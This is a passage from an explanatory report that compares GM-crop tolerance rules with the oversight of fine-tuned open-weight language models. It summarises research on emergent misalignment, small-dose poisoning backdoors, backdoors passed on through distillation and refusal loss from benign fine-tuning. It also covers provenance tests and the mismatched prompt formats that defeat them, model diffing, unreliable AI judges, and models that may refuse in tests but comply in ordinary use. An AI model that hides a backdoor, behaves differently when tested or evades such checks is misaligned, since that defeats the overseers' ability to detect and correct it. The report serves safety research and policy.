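Emergent misalignment also differs from weakened refusals. Models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. A regulator who tested only refusals could therefore approve a model that gives malicious advice in response to harmless requests.

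It's hard to say how likely this is to happen by accident. All 6,000 coding answers were flawed, whereas an ordinary collection of code contains both good and bad examples. Betley and colleagues note that most studies have used at least partly artificial data. One study that used incorrect answers written by people found broad misalignment, but the affected models also tended to become incoherent.

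The evidence on open-weight models is particularly mixed. Betley and colleagues observed the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct but found it nearly absent in weaker models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across seeds, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. It also cites a study that found rates well under 1%.

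*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that minor features of the training data can change the result. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of the recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the effect. Many studies use at most about fifty questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and report one overall rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and applied it to eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They left out test items from the same field as the training data, so that a model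 trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often misbehaved in very different ways, although Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. Under a limit of, say, 5% misaligned answers, a model that flatters its users would count the same as one that gives them dangerous instructions. GM thresholds avoid this problem because a laboratory measures each event separately and regulators have already assessed the approved ones.

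### Small doses and missing knowledge

GM thresholds also assume that concentration matters, but for some hidden behaviours it may not. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the documents made up a much smaller share of its training data, yet the backdoor worked just as well. A limit set as a percentage of training data would therefore have become less protective as the models grew. However, the researchers planted the documents on purpose and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that stray documents would have such an effect, or that so few could teach a dangerous skill.

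Once a model's safeguards fail, its capabilities depend on what it has learned. The thousands of deliberately altered models that Casper and colleagues counted can give help that the originals refused, so refusal training evidently hides a capability without removing it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether data filtering can stop a capability from forming. They removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. The missing knowledge was also far harder to restore than in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool put in front of them. It's also uncertain how well these results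 carry over to other models, since filtering failed in the test on gpt-oss.

A developer who filters the pretraining data well can worry less about harmless fine-tuning, because a model that stops refusing can't reveal what it never learned. Choosing the pretraining data does less to prevent emergent misalignment, which requires no specialist knowledge. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) that compared four choices of pretraining data. Narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment with all four, including the one that had produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

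## Can an unintended capability in a model be detected and traced?

A positive result from an event-specific PCR test shows both that a genetic modification is present and which event it is. AI models need separate tests for detection and tracing. A safety test can show that a model answers harmful requests but not where the fault came from, while a provenance test can show that the model descends from a particular base model without showing whether it has lost a safeguard.

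### Testing for a parent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs no access to the suspect model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative still produces many of the same words as its parent. The tester sends both models the same random prompts, picked so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often their first words match.

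Any two models will sometimes agree by chance, so the tester also measures how often the suspect model agrees with control models that can't be its ancestors. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with each control. The significance threshold gets stricter as the number of controls rises, which keeps the overall risk of mistaking chance for ancestry at 5%.

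Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the candidate 40% of the time and with the closest control 30% of the time. The gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 32% and 30%, the gap would be about one standard error, which is not significant. With 10,000 prompts, even that small gap would be significant, but it might only mean that the two models had trained on similar text. This is why Nikolić and colleagues found more true derivatives, but also more false matches, when they used more prompts.

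The test was evaluated on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives (its recall). Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models, and to under 10% on a more varied set that included medical and coding models.

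Many models have more than one ancestor, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces a list of likely ancestors. The method checks whether any candidate is significantly closer to the suspect model than the candidates are on average. If so, it moves the closest one to the list and repeats the check until no remaining candidate is significantly closer. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. The method is mathematically guaranteed to miss an ancestor no more than 5% of the time, but the guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large. Qiu and colleagues normally used 100,000 prompts, on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

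They also suggest using the test's p-value as evidence that a model is *not* a derivative. This needs caution, because a high p-value means only that the test found no link, and a test with too few prompts would often miss a real one.

### What defeats these tests

The most serious problem so far is mismatched prompt formats. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested several methods on 770 pairs of models drawn from 56 public ones. When they set each method to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of related pairs. Half of the source models were pretrained models given plain text, while many of the suspect models were given prompts in a chat format. For that half, the test found just 2% of related pairs. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, the test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly better than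 their own method did.

Stemma uses multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, whose ancestry scholars trace through shared variants. With 40 such questions, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at the same 1% rate of false matches.

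A 1% false-match rate is low enough for investigating one suspect model, but not for screening a whole repository. Hugging Face has about 2.9 million models, so testing all of them against one base model could produce nearly 30,000 false matches. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement.

Heavy modification can also hide which base model a model came from. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called LLMPrint on about 700 fine-tuned or quantized derivatives of five base models. Most of the few derivatives that LLMPrint failed to link to their base model had lost a lot of general ability, so probably not many people would want to use them.

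Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cover developers who know how the test works and try to defeat it. This matters less for accidental faults, since a developer who is unaware of a fault has no reason to hide it. But some developers may hide a model's origin for other reasons, such as avoiding licence terms.

### Reading ancestry from the weights

A tester who can download a model's weights can examine them directly instead of relying on its outputs. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares a small sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 base models. This takes about two minutes on a laptop for a model with 7 billion parameters. In a trial on 15 public models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, but even if those comparisons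 were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 2.8%.

The tool can also work out the recipe of a merged model. Let *y* be the merged model's sampled weights, *x*₀ those of the shared base model and *x*ᵢ those of each parent. Most merging methods are close to a weighted average, so

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σ *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀)

where *β*ᵢ is the share of parent *i*. Subtracting the base matters because the parents' weights are otherwise almost identical, which makes the shares impossible to estimate reliably. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

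This would help a regulator catch "blending down", which a laboratory can't detect in soy. If a developer merged a model that had lost its safeguards with a clean one, a tester who had both parent models could detect the mixture by comparing the weights.

However, a model's weights cannot be used to trace distillation, because a student model starts from its own base and learns from the teacher's outputs. Its weights point to the base, not the teacher. Cloud and colleagues used distillation to pass on a fondness for owls, and Dubiński and colleagues used it to pass on a backdoor. Distillation, the route most like stray pollen, is therefore among the hardest to trace. Tests of outputs may work better, as Zhang and colleagues included distilled models among the relatives they tested Stemma on finding.

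Models also help make other models by writing, filtering or grading training data. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) point out that many of these contributions leave little or no trace in the weights. They used an AI agent to search the public documents behind four model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. In several cases the developers hadn't known about them. The true number is probably higher, since the agent could find only documented dependencies.

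### Declared lineage

Food law relies on paperwork as well as tests, and model repositories have some paperwork too. A developer on Hugging Face can fill in a field naming the base model, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a study in which more than 60% of the models there had no documented parent. Some of those models have no parent to name, so the share of derivatives with no documented parent is probably smaller. Training data are also hard to trace. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied about 152,000 models, nearly all "liked" by at least one user, and could link only about 40,000 to a training dataset.

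Other details are often missing too, even for models that people use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated a "bill of materials", a kind of ingredient list, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. They always included basic identifying details, and about 39% named a dataset. The section on limitations, safety and evaluation was only 20% complete. The score measures whether fields are filled in and doesn't check that the entries are true.

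Wrong records can be harder to spot than missing ones. In 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that a Huawei model was derived from one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. In a GM dispute, the parties can go back to the counter sample. An equivalent is easy to keep for public weights because anyone can store an exact copy.

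### How many prompts are enough?

Finding the trait in a model raises the same sampling problem as finding GM seeds in a lot. Suppose a tester gives a model 288 randomly chosen harmful requests, the number Cao and colleagues used, and it refuses them all. The formula for seeds then gives 95% confidence that the model answers fewer than about 1.0% of such requests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 requests, all refused.

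This holds only for the kinds of requests tested. An inspector can draw seeds at random from a lot, but there is no complete set of the harmful requests people might make to sample from, so test prompts are usually ones that researchers collected or wrote. A model could refuse every harmful request in English and answer the same requests in another language.

An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness in one area. SORRY-Bench, a widely used safety test, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as terrorism and financial crime. A model that answered all ten requests in one category and refused the rest would have an overall failure rate of just 2.3%. Even if a model refused all ten, that would show only that its failure rate in that category is below about 26%.

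Users can also repeat a request. If a model has an independent 1% chance of answering a dangerous request each time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Someone with a copy of the weights on their own computer can do this with very little effort or money.

### Why safety scores shift

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used SORRY-Bench to test how repeatable such scores are. They fine-tuned two small open models on everyday instructions, five times each with different random seeds, and saved copies during training. In the most extreme case, the same model fine-tuned on the same data answered 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

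Scores also changed when they tested the same weights twice. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.7, one fine-tuned model first criticized the user for requesting abusive text about Asian students, but wrote such text on another attempt. Repeat scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama versions but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones, so no single correction would make results at different temperatures comparable.

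Most studies use another AI model to score the answers, which adds errors of its own. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two AI judges score the answers of 21 open-weight models. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99), but only weakly on how often they complied with harmful ones (0.36). On one test, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of harmful requests according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other, so it would pass a 1% limit under the first judge and fail under the second.

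Most of the disagreements were over borderline answers, such as those that open with a warning and then give partial help. One of the researchers checked 50 of these disagreements and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. Both figures can't be right if the judges gave different labels each time, because a human label can match only one of them. The check therefore doesn't settle which judge is more reliable.

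Judges may also record compliance when the model hasn't given the user what they asked for. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use on a relative, the model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as compliance. When the request is for dangerous knowledge, it matters even more whether the answer is useful, and checking that takes an expert.

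### When a test finds nothing

A clean test result is even weaker evidence if the trait appears only under certain conditions. A thousand test prompts without a woman's name would not have revealed the French-language backdoor that Dubiński and colleagues' student model inherited.

Refusals can hide a capability too. A tester who wants to know what an open-weight model can do has to try to remove the refusals first, for example by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. Even then, the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since someone with more skill, better data or more computing power may get more out of it.

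A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, a problem PCR doesn't have because maize DNA is the same in the laboratory as in the field. Test prompts tend to look alike, and many are a single blunt request without the background that a real user would give. A model could respond to this pattern by refusing in the test and complying elsewhere, even if nobody trained it to. Some large models show signs of recognising tests, but it is unclear how common this is among small derivatives. Published prompts can also end up in training data, and a model may then learn to refuse those prompts in particular.

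### Comparing a derivative with its base

A tester with both the original and modified weights can compare them to look for what changed, instead of guessing which prompts will reveal it. Researchers call this model diffing, and it is the closest equivalent to an event-specific test for GM crops.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the derivative's and finds the few directions in each layer in which fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity most. While the model runs, the method flags a prompt if the activity it produces lines up unusually well with one of these directions, compared with ordinary prompts. The tester doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger or have the training data.

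The paper also tried a simpler measure, the total size of the difference in activity between the two models. This measure couldn't distinguish a planted backdoor from safety training, because both changed the models a lot. A limit on how far a derivative may differ from its base would therefore penalise safety improvements along with faults.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next word to find words that fine-tuning made more or less likely. These shifts show up even in unrelated text. A model fine-tuned on medical questions might favour medical words slightly more when continuing a football report. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) is closest to the problem of unintended change. It compares internal activity on general text to predict a modification's side effects, and reports high accuracy in three settings, including harmless fine-tuning. The method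 may miss changes in specialised fields that general text hardly covers.

| Method | What the tester compares | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Watch the Weights* | Weights, then activity on each prompt | Both sets of weights |
| *Reviving Your MNEME* | Internal activity on general text | Internal activity of both models |
| *Diff Mining* | Probabilities of the next word | Full probabilities from both models |

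Open-weight models meet all these requirements as long as the tester knows the base model, so finding the trait this way depends on tracing the model's source. Bin Adil and Aamir note that a fine-tune can match two versions of Mistral-7B equally well. If a tester subtracted the wrong version, some of Mistral's own updates would look like the fine-tuner's changes.

Even with the right base, a difference between the models can be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how hard it is to attribute a feature found in the derivative to the fine-tuning. One reason, given in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is that some methods train a separate "dictionary" to break internal activity into recognisable features. What looks like a difference between the models can come partly from that dictionary. In a toy model, such a pattern appeared with one combination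 of dictionary size and number of true features and vanished with another. The tester also has to look in the right place, since the change in Cao and colleagues' weakened models appeared only just before the answer began.

PCR measures how much of one known sequence is present. Model diffing produces a set of changes that a person or another AI model must interpret. It can find changes nobody was looking for, which PCR can't, but it doesn't produce a percentage that a regulator could compare with a limit.

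### What a testing laboratory would still need

GM laboratories rely on reference material, validated methods and trials in which several laboratories measure the same sample. Reference material should be the easiest of these to provide for AI models, because every copy of a set of weights is identical and costs almost nothing to send. Bin Adil and Aamir already publish their samples of 37 base models. There still seems to be no set of derivatives with agreed values, such as a derivative known to answer 5% of a standard list of harmful requests at a stated temperature. Disagreement between judges would make even that value hard to establish.

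Validation is much further behind. The EU's reference laboratory holds every test for GM material in feed to the same standard of precision, but developers of model-diffing methods measure success in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that *Watch the Weights* counts how many prompts with a backdoor trigger it catches. Another leading method, the Activation Difference Lens, has an AI grader score a written description of what the fine-tuning was for, and it was not tested on backdoors. The published results therefore can't show which method works better.

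The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is the closest thing here to a trial between laboratories, and the older methods did badly in it. LLMPrint, whose developers had reported high detection rates, found only 7.1% of related pairs. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so another group should repeat the comparison. Still, validation is meant to catch this sort of problem, where a good test fails because the prompt format has changed.

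Current methods can detect large losses of refusal, especially if a tester runs the derivative and its base side by side with the same prompts, settings and judge. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, training on instructions raised the number of harmful requests Llama-3.1-8B answered from 2 of 288 to about 98 or more. Chance or errors by the judge could not plausibly explain an increase that large, but either could explain a rise from 0.3% to 1.4%, which would be a change from one answer to four. A regulator could therefore enforce a rule against large losses of refusal today, but not a tolerance as fine as the 0.9% or 0.1% used for GM material.

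## What do current AI rules tolerate in modified models?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any US state has set a limit on how much a modified language model's safeguards may weaken. Their rules depend mostly on how much computing power went into a model and on who trained it. A small developer can therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident without breaching any duty to test for it. China comes closer to a numerical limit, but only for services offered to the public.

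In one experiment, Cao and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 everyday instructions, which raised the share of harmful requests it answered from under 1% to 59%. As a test case, suppose a small company made the same model, didn't notice the change and published the weights on Hugging Face.

### The EU's one-third line

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic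 calculations a computer performs.

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

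The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computation for a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, someone modifying a large model would have become a provider more easily than someone modifying a small one.

If a model's size stays the same, fine-tuning it on a third as much data as its original training takes roughly a third as much computing power. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a developer would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. Even at a generous 500 tokens each, 1,600 instructions total only 800,000 tokens, about one six-millionth of that amount. Merging can change a model without further training, so a merged model might never exceed the threshold.

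The European Commission wrote that few modifications would currently meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden.

Like the limits on the number of edits in gene-edited plants, the one-third threshold measures the size of a change, not its effect. The Commission chose it because it expected a very large modification to change a model significantly. That is plausible, but the experiments with harmless fine-tuning show that a small modification can also change a model significantly.

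The one-third line is not absolute, because the guidelines aren't binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. If a fine-tune that used little compute stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk, the Commission could argue that the risk had changed significantly. But its FAQ presents the line almost as a fixed rule, so a developer who relied on it would have a reasonable defence. The Commission couldn't make that argument about the company in the example, because training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the level for systemic risk.

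A modifier who crosses the threshold generally has to document only the modification and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full safety duties and must notify the Commission. Some hobbyists may have none of these duties, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though this can include models supplied for free.

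### What remains with the original developer

The Commission makes anyone who heavily modifies a model responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original developer remains responsible for smaller, more predictable changes.

Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, lists a model's release strategy and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk. Signatories must also consider versions of their most advanced models that have few safeguards or none. The Code does not mention accidental loss of safeguards through harmless fine-tuning, but a developer who has assessed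 the model without safeguards has already examined the worst result of such an accident.

Signatories must also make it easier for people who modify their models to report serious incidents. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives a signatory 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to send a first report to the authorities. A base model's developer might learn about a dangerous derivative from a modifier's report, but usually only after the derivative had contributed to an incident.

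For models below the systemic-risk level, the Act requires neither the original developer nor the modifier to check whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Most of the models in the fine-tuning experiments are probably in this group.

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties still. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and it has strict conditions:

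- The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, although it may contain proportionate safety restrictions.
- The provider does not charge for the model.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.

Many open-weight models don't qualify. The guidelines exclude licences that require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does above 700 million monthly users.

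The exemption rests partly on the idea that an open model is already transparent. This is doubtful for derivatives, because published weights don't show what data a modifier used or whether they tested the result. A modifier who exceeded the one-third threshold could be exempt from documenting the modification if the model had no systemic risk and met the conditions above.

### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

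The Code contains something that looks more like a GM tolerance. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular systemic risk, and then has less to do. The Code sets three conditions for this:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
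- There are no known differences, including in safety measures, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The new model doesn't have to descend from the reference. What matters is how the two compare, so the developer needs no provenance test.

Developers must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The EU's feed rule instead resolves doubt in the importer's favor.

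If the fine-tune in the example had started from a signatory's own systemic-risk model, the second condition might not have caught the problem, because the model's capability scores could stay the same while its refusals disappeared. The third condition would catch it only if someone knew or had reason to suspect that the refusals were weaker. A developer who never tested them could claim that there were no "known differences", much as a cereal maker without test results could claim that it knew of no GM soy. That defence would be weak today because the risk is well known.

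The Code does not require a developer to publish a summary of its risk report for a model that qualifies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can also avoid independent outside evaluation by showing that a model is similarly safe. These exemptions are sizeable, which makes the quality of the reference model important.

A reference model has normally gone through the Code's full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks. But a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without this assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The comparison could therefore be with a model that nobody has properly assessed. The 0.9% rule for food avoids this problem by covering only approved crops.

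### A ban that depends on safeguards

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The political agreement behind the amendments did not change the core duties of general-purpose model providers, according to the website Your AI Reference.

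The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. This rule comes closest to the idea of "technically unavoidable" presence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the ban's wording. A provider may not market a system designed to produce such material, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome." So the ban can apply to a provider who never intended the result.

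The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says that adequate safeguards, such as data cleaning and refusal training, must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Lawmakers set no percentage threshold. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, considering whether it is an open-source release. People who accidentally generate the material while using a system for something else do not break the ban.

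Suppose a company fine-tunes an image generator on holiday photographs and the model stops refusing to undress people in images. The amount of computing power used for the fine-tuning would be irrelevant. If the company sold an app built on the model, the legal questions would be whether it should have foreseen the problem, whether users could reproduce it and whether the app had adequate safeguards.

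The ban covers outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification", which protects a developer whose system produces such outcomes only after someone else has substantially altered it. Neither the article nor the preamble's explanation of it defines the phrase. A short fine-tune uses very little computing power but may still remove a safeguard completely, so regulators will have to decide whether to judge significance by the computing power used or by the effect on the system.

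The ban also applies to AI systems, meaning products built around models, so it is less clear how it applies to someone who publishes only weights. It covers only two kinds of harmful output, so it would not apply to a language model that started giving instructions for making weapons.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce model providers' duties on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and focused on systemic risk. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, through which it could learn of some weakened derivatives.

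### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, which Huxiu sees as a step towards regulating the training process itself. But a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because it would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

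The law would treat the same change differently if the frontier developer made it, because frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that, from January 2027, large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Huxiu notes that under the Illinois law, developing a model can also trigger duties, not just releasing it. An auditor could conceivably ask a large developer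 how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, but the company in the example would have no auditor.

Three federal proposals, none of which is law, would go further. The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. For open weights, a block would be most useful at that point, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Any approval system would need a rule on whether approval of a base model extends to its derivatives.

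### Voluntary review, China and model hubs

The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a start-up association.

A common argument for excluding open models from government testing is that bad actors can remove the safeguards within minutes, so the government learns little about the versions they will use by testing the original. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that ordinary use of open models carries risks too. The reply is most convincing for accidental changes. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service usually wants to keep the model's refusals, and it could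 learn from a review how well they survive.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to tests for unexpected behaviour. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, required a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. It also required any service built on another company's foundation model to use one on file with the authorities. The document became the basis for a national standard in 2025.

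China's limits tolerate failed refusals on up to 5% of the questions in a specified test, whether or not the failures are deliberate. But the questions reflect what the Chinese government considers harmful, including political content, so the unmodified Llama might fail as well. The limits apply to services for the public in China, not to the publication of weights.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face could set their own limits, but the thousands of deliberately weakened models that Casper and colleagues counted suggest that the loss of refusals is not enough to get a model removed. EU law doesn't require much more of hubs in this respect, since the European Commission says the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the repository that hosts it. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on models that fail a safety assessment could work through hubs and cloud companies, since most people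 depend on them to find or run a model. Hubs would then enforce the ban, but someone else would still have to test the models.

### Tolerance or gap?

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Does it apply to the company's fine-tune? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU duties for modifiers | A significant change, normally more than a third of the original computing power | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Being a signatory with a systemic-risk model | No |
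| EU ban on abusive images | Intended or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | No, but it could apply to an image generator |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own computing power; revenue for the heaviest duties | No |
| New York and Illinois laws (from 2027) | Being a large frontier developer | No |
| US voluntary review | Taking part; apparently closed models only | No |
| China's refusal limits | Measured refusals in a public service | Only if someone offers it as a service there |

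Some of these exclusions are deliberate. The Commission considered small modifications and decided to spare their makers the paperwork, and the American revenue thresholds spare small companies. These are decisions about who should bear the burden of regulation, not findings that a weakened safeguard is acceptable below some level. A food producer who relies on the 0.9% rule must show that it took appropriate steps, whereas a developer below the one-third line doesn't have to show anything, whether or not it was careful.

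ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, falls outside the Commission's definition of a general-purpose model without any such decision. Anyone can download its smallest version. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, calculate that even this version took about ten times the computing power at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose. But the Commission also requires a model to generate language, images or video, which ESM3 does not. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, although they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective and that other researchers doubt such tools add much risk. The Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider when assessing systemic risk, so its drafters evidently had such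 models in mind. Under the Commission's current reading, a developer could fine-tune ESM3 in a way that made it more dangerous and still have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model.

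## Where do model weights differ from seed lots?

A seed lot is a mixture, so if it is 0.5% GM, one seed in every 200 carries the genetic modification. Everyone who downloads a published model gets the same file, so if fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals, they are missing from every copy. A percentage threshold for models therefore has to measure behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers, rather than the share of copies with the fault.

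A regulator could stay closer to the precedent by treating all the derivatives of a base model as the lot. If five derivatives in 1,000 had stopped refusing harmful requests, the lot would be 0.5% faulty. That figure would help show whether the base model's safeguards are too fragile, but it would measure risk poorly because people don't choose models at random. A miller can't pick the GM grains out of a silo, whereas every model on Hugging Face has its own name and page, so someone who wants one without refusals can go straight to it. EFSA excluded papayas from its guidance on low-level traces for a similar reason.

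Identical copies make a regulator's job easier in one respect. An inspector has to sample every seed lot, but testing one copy of a model covers all the others, as long as users run it with the same settings. The output still varies with users' requests and the random selection of words. A percentage threshold could therefore work, but neither 0.9% nor 0.1% would apply, since both are shares of a physical quantity.

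### Repeating a rare failure

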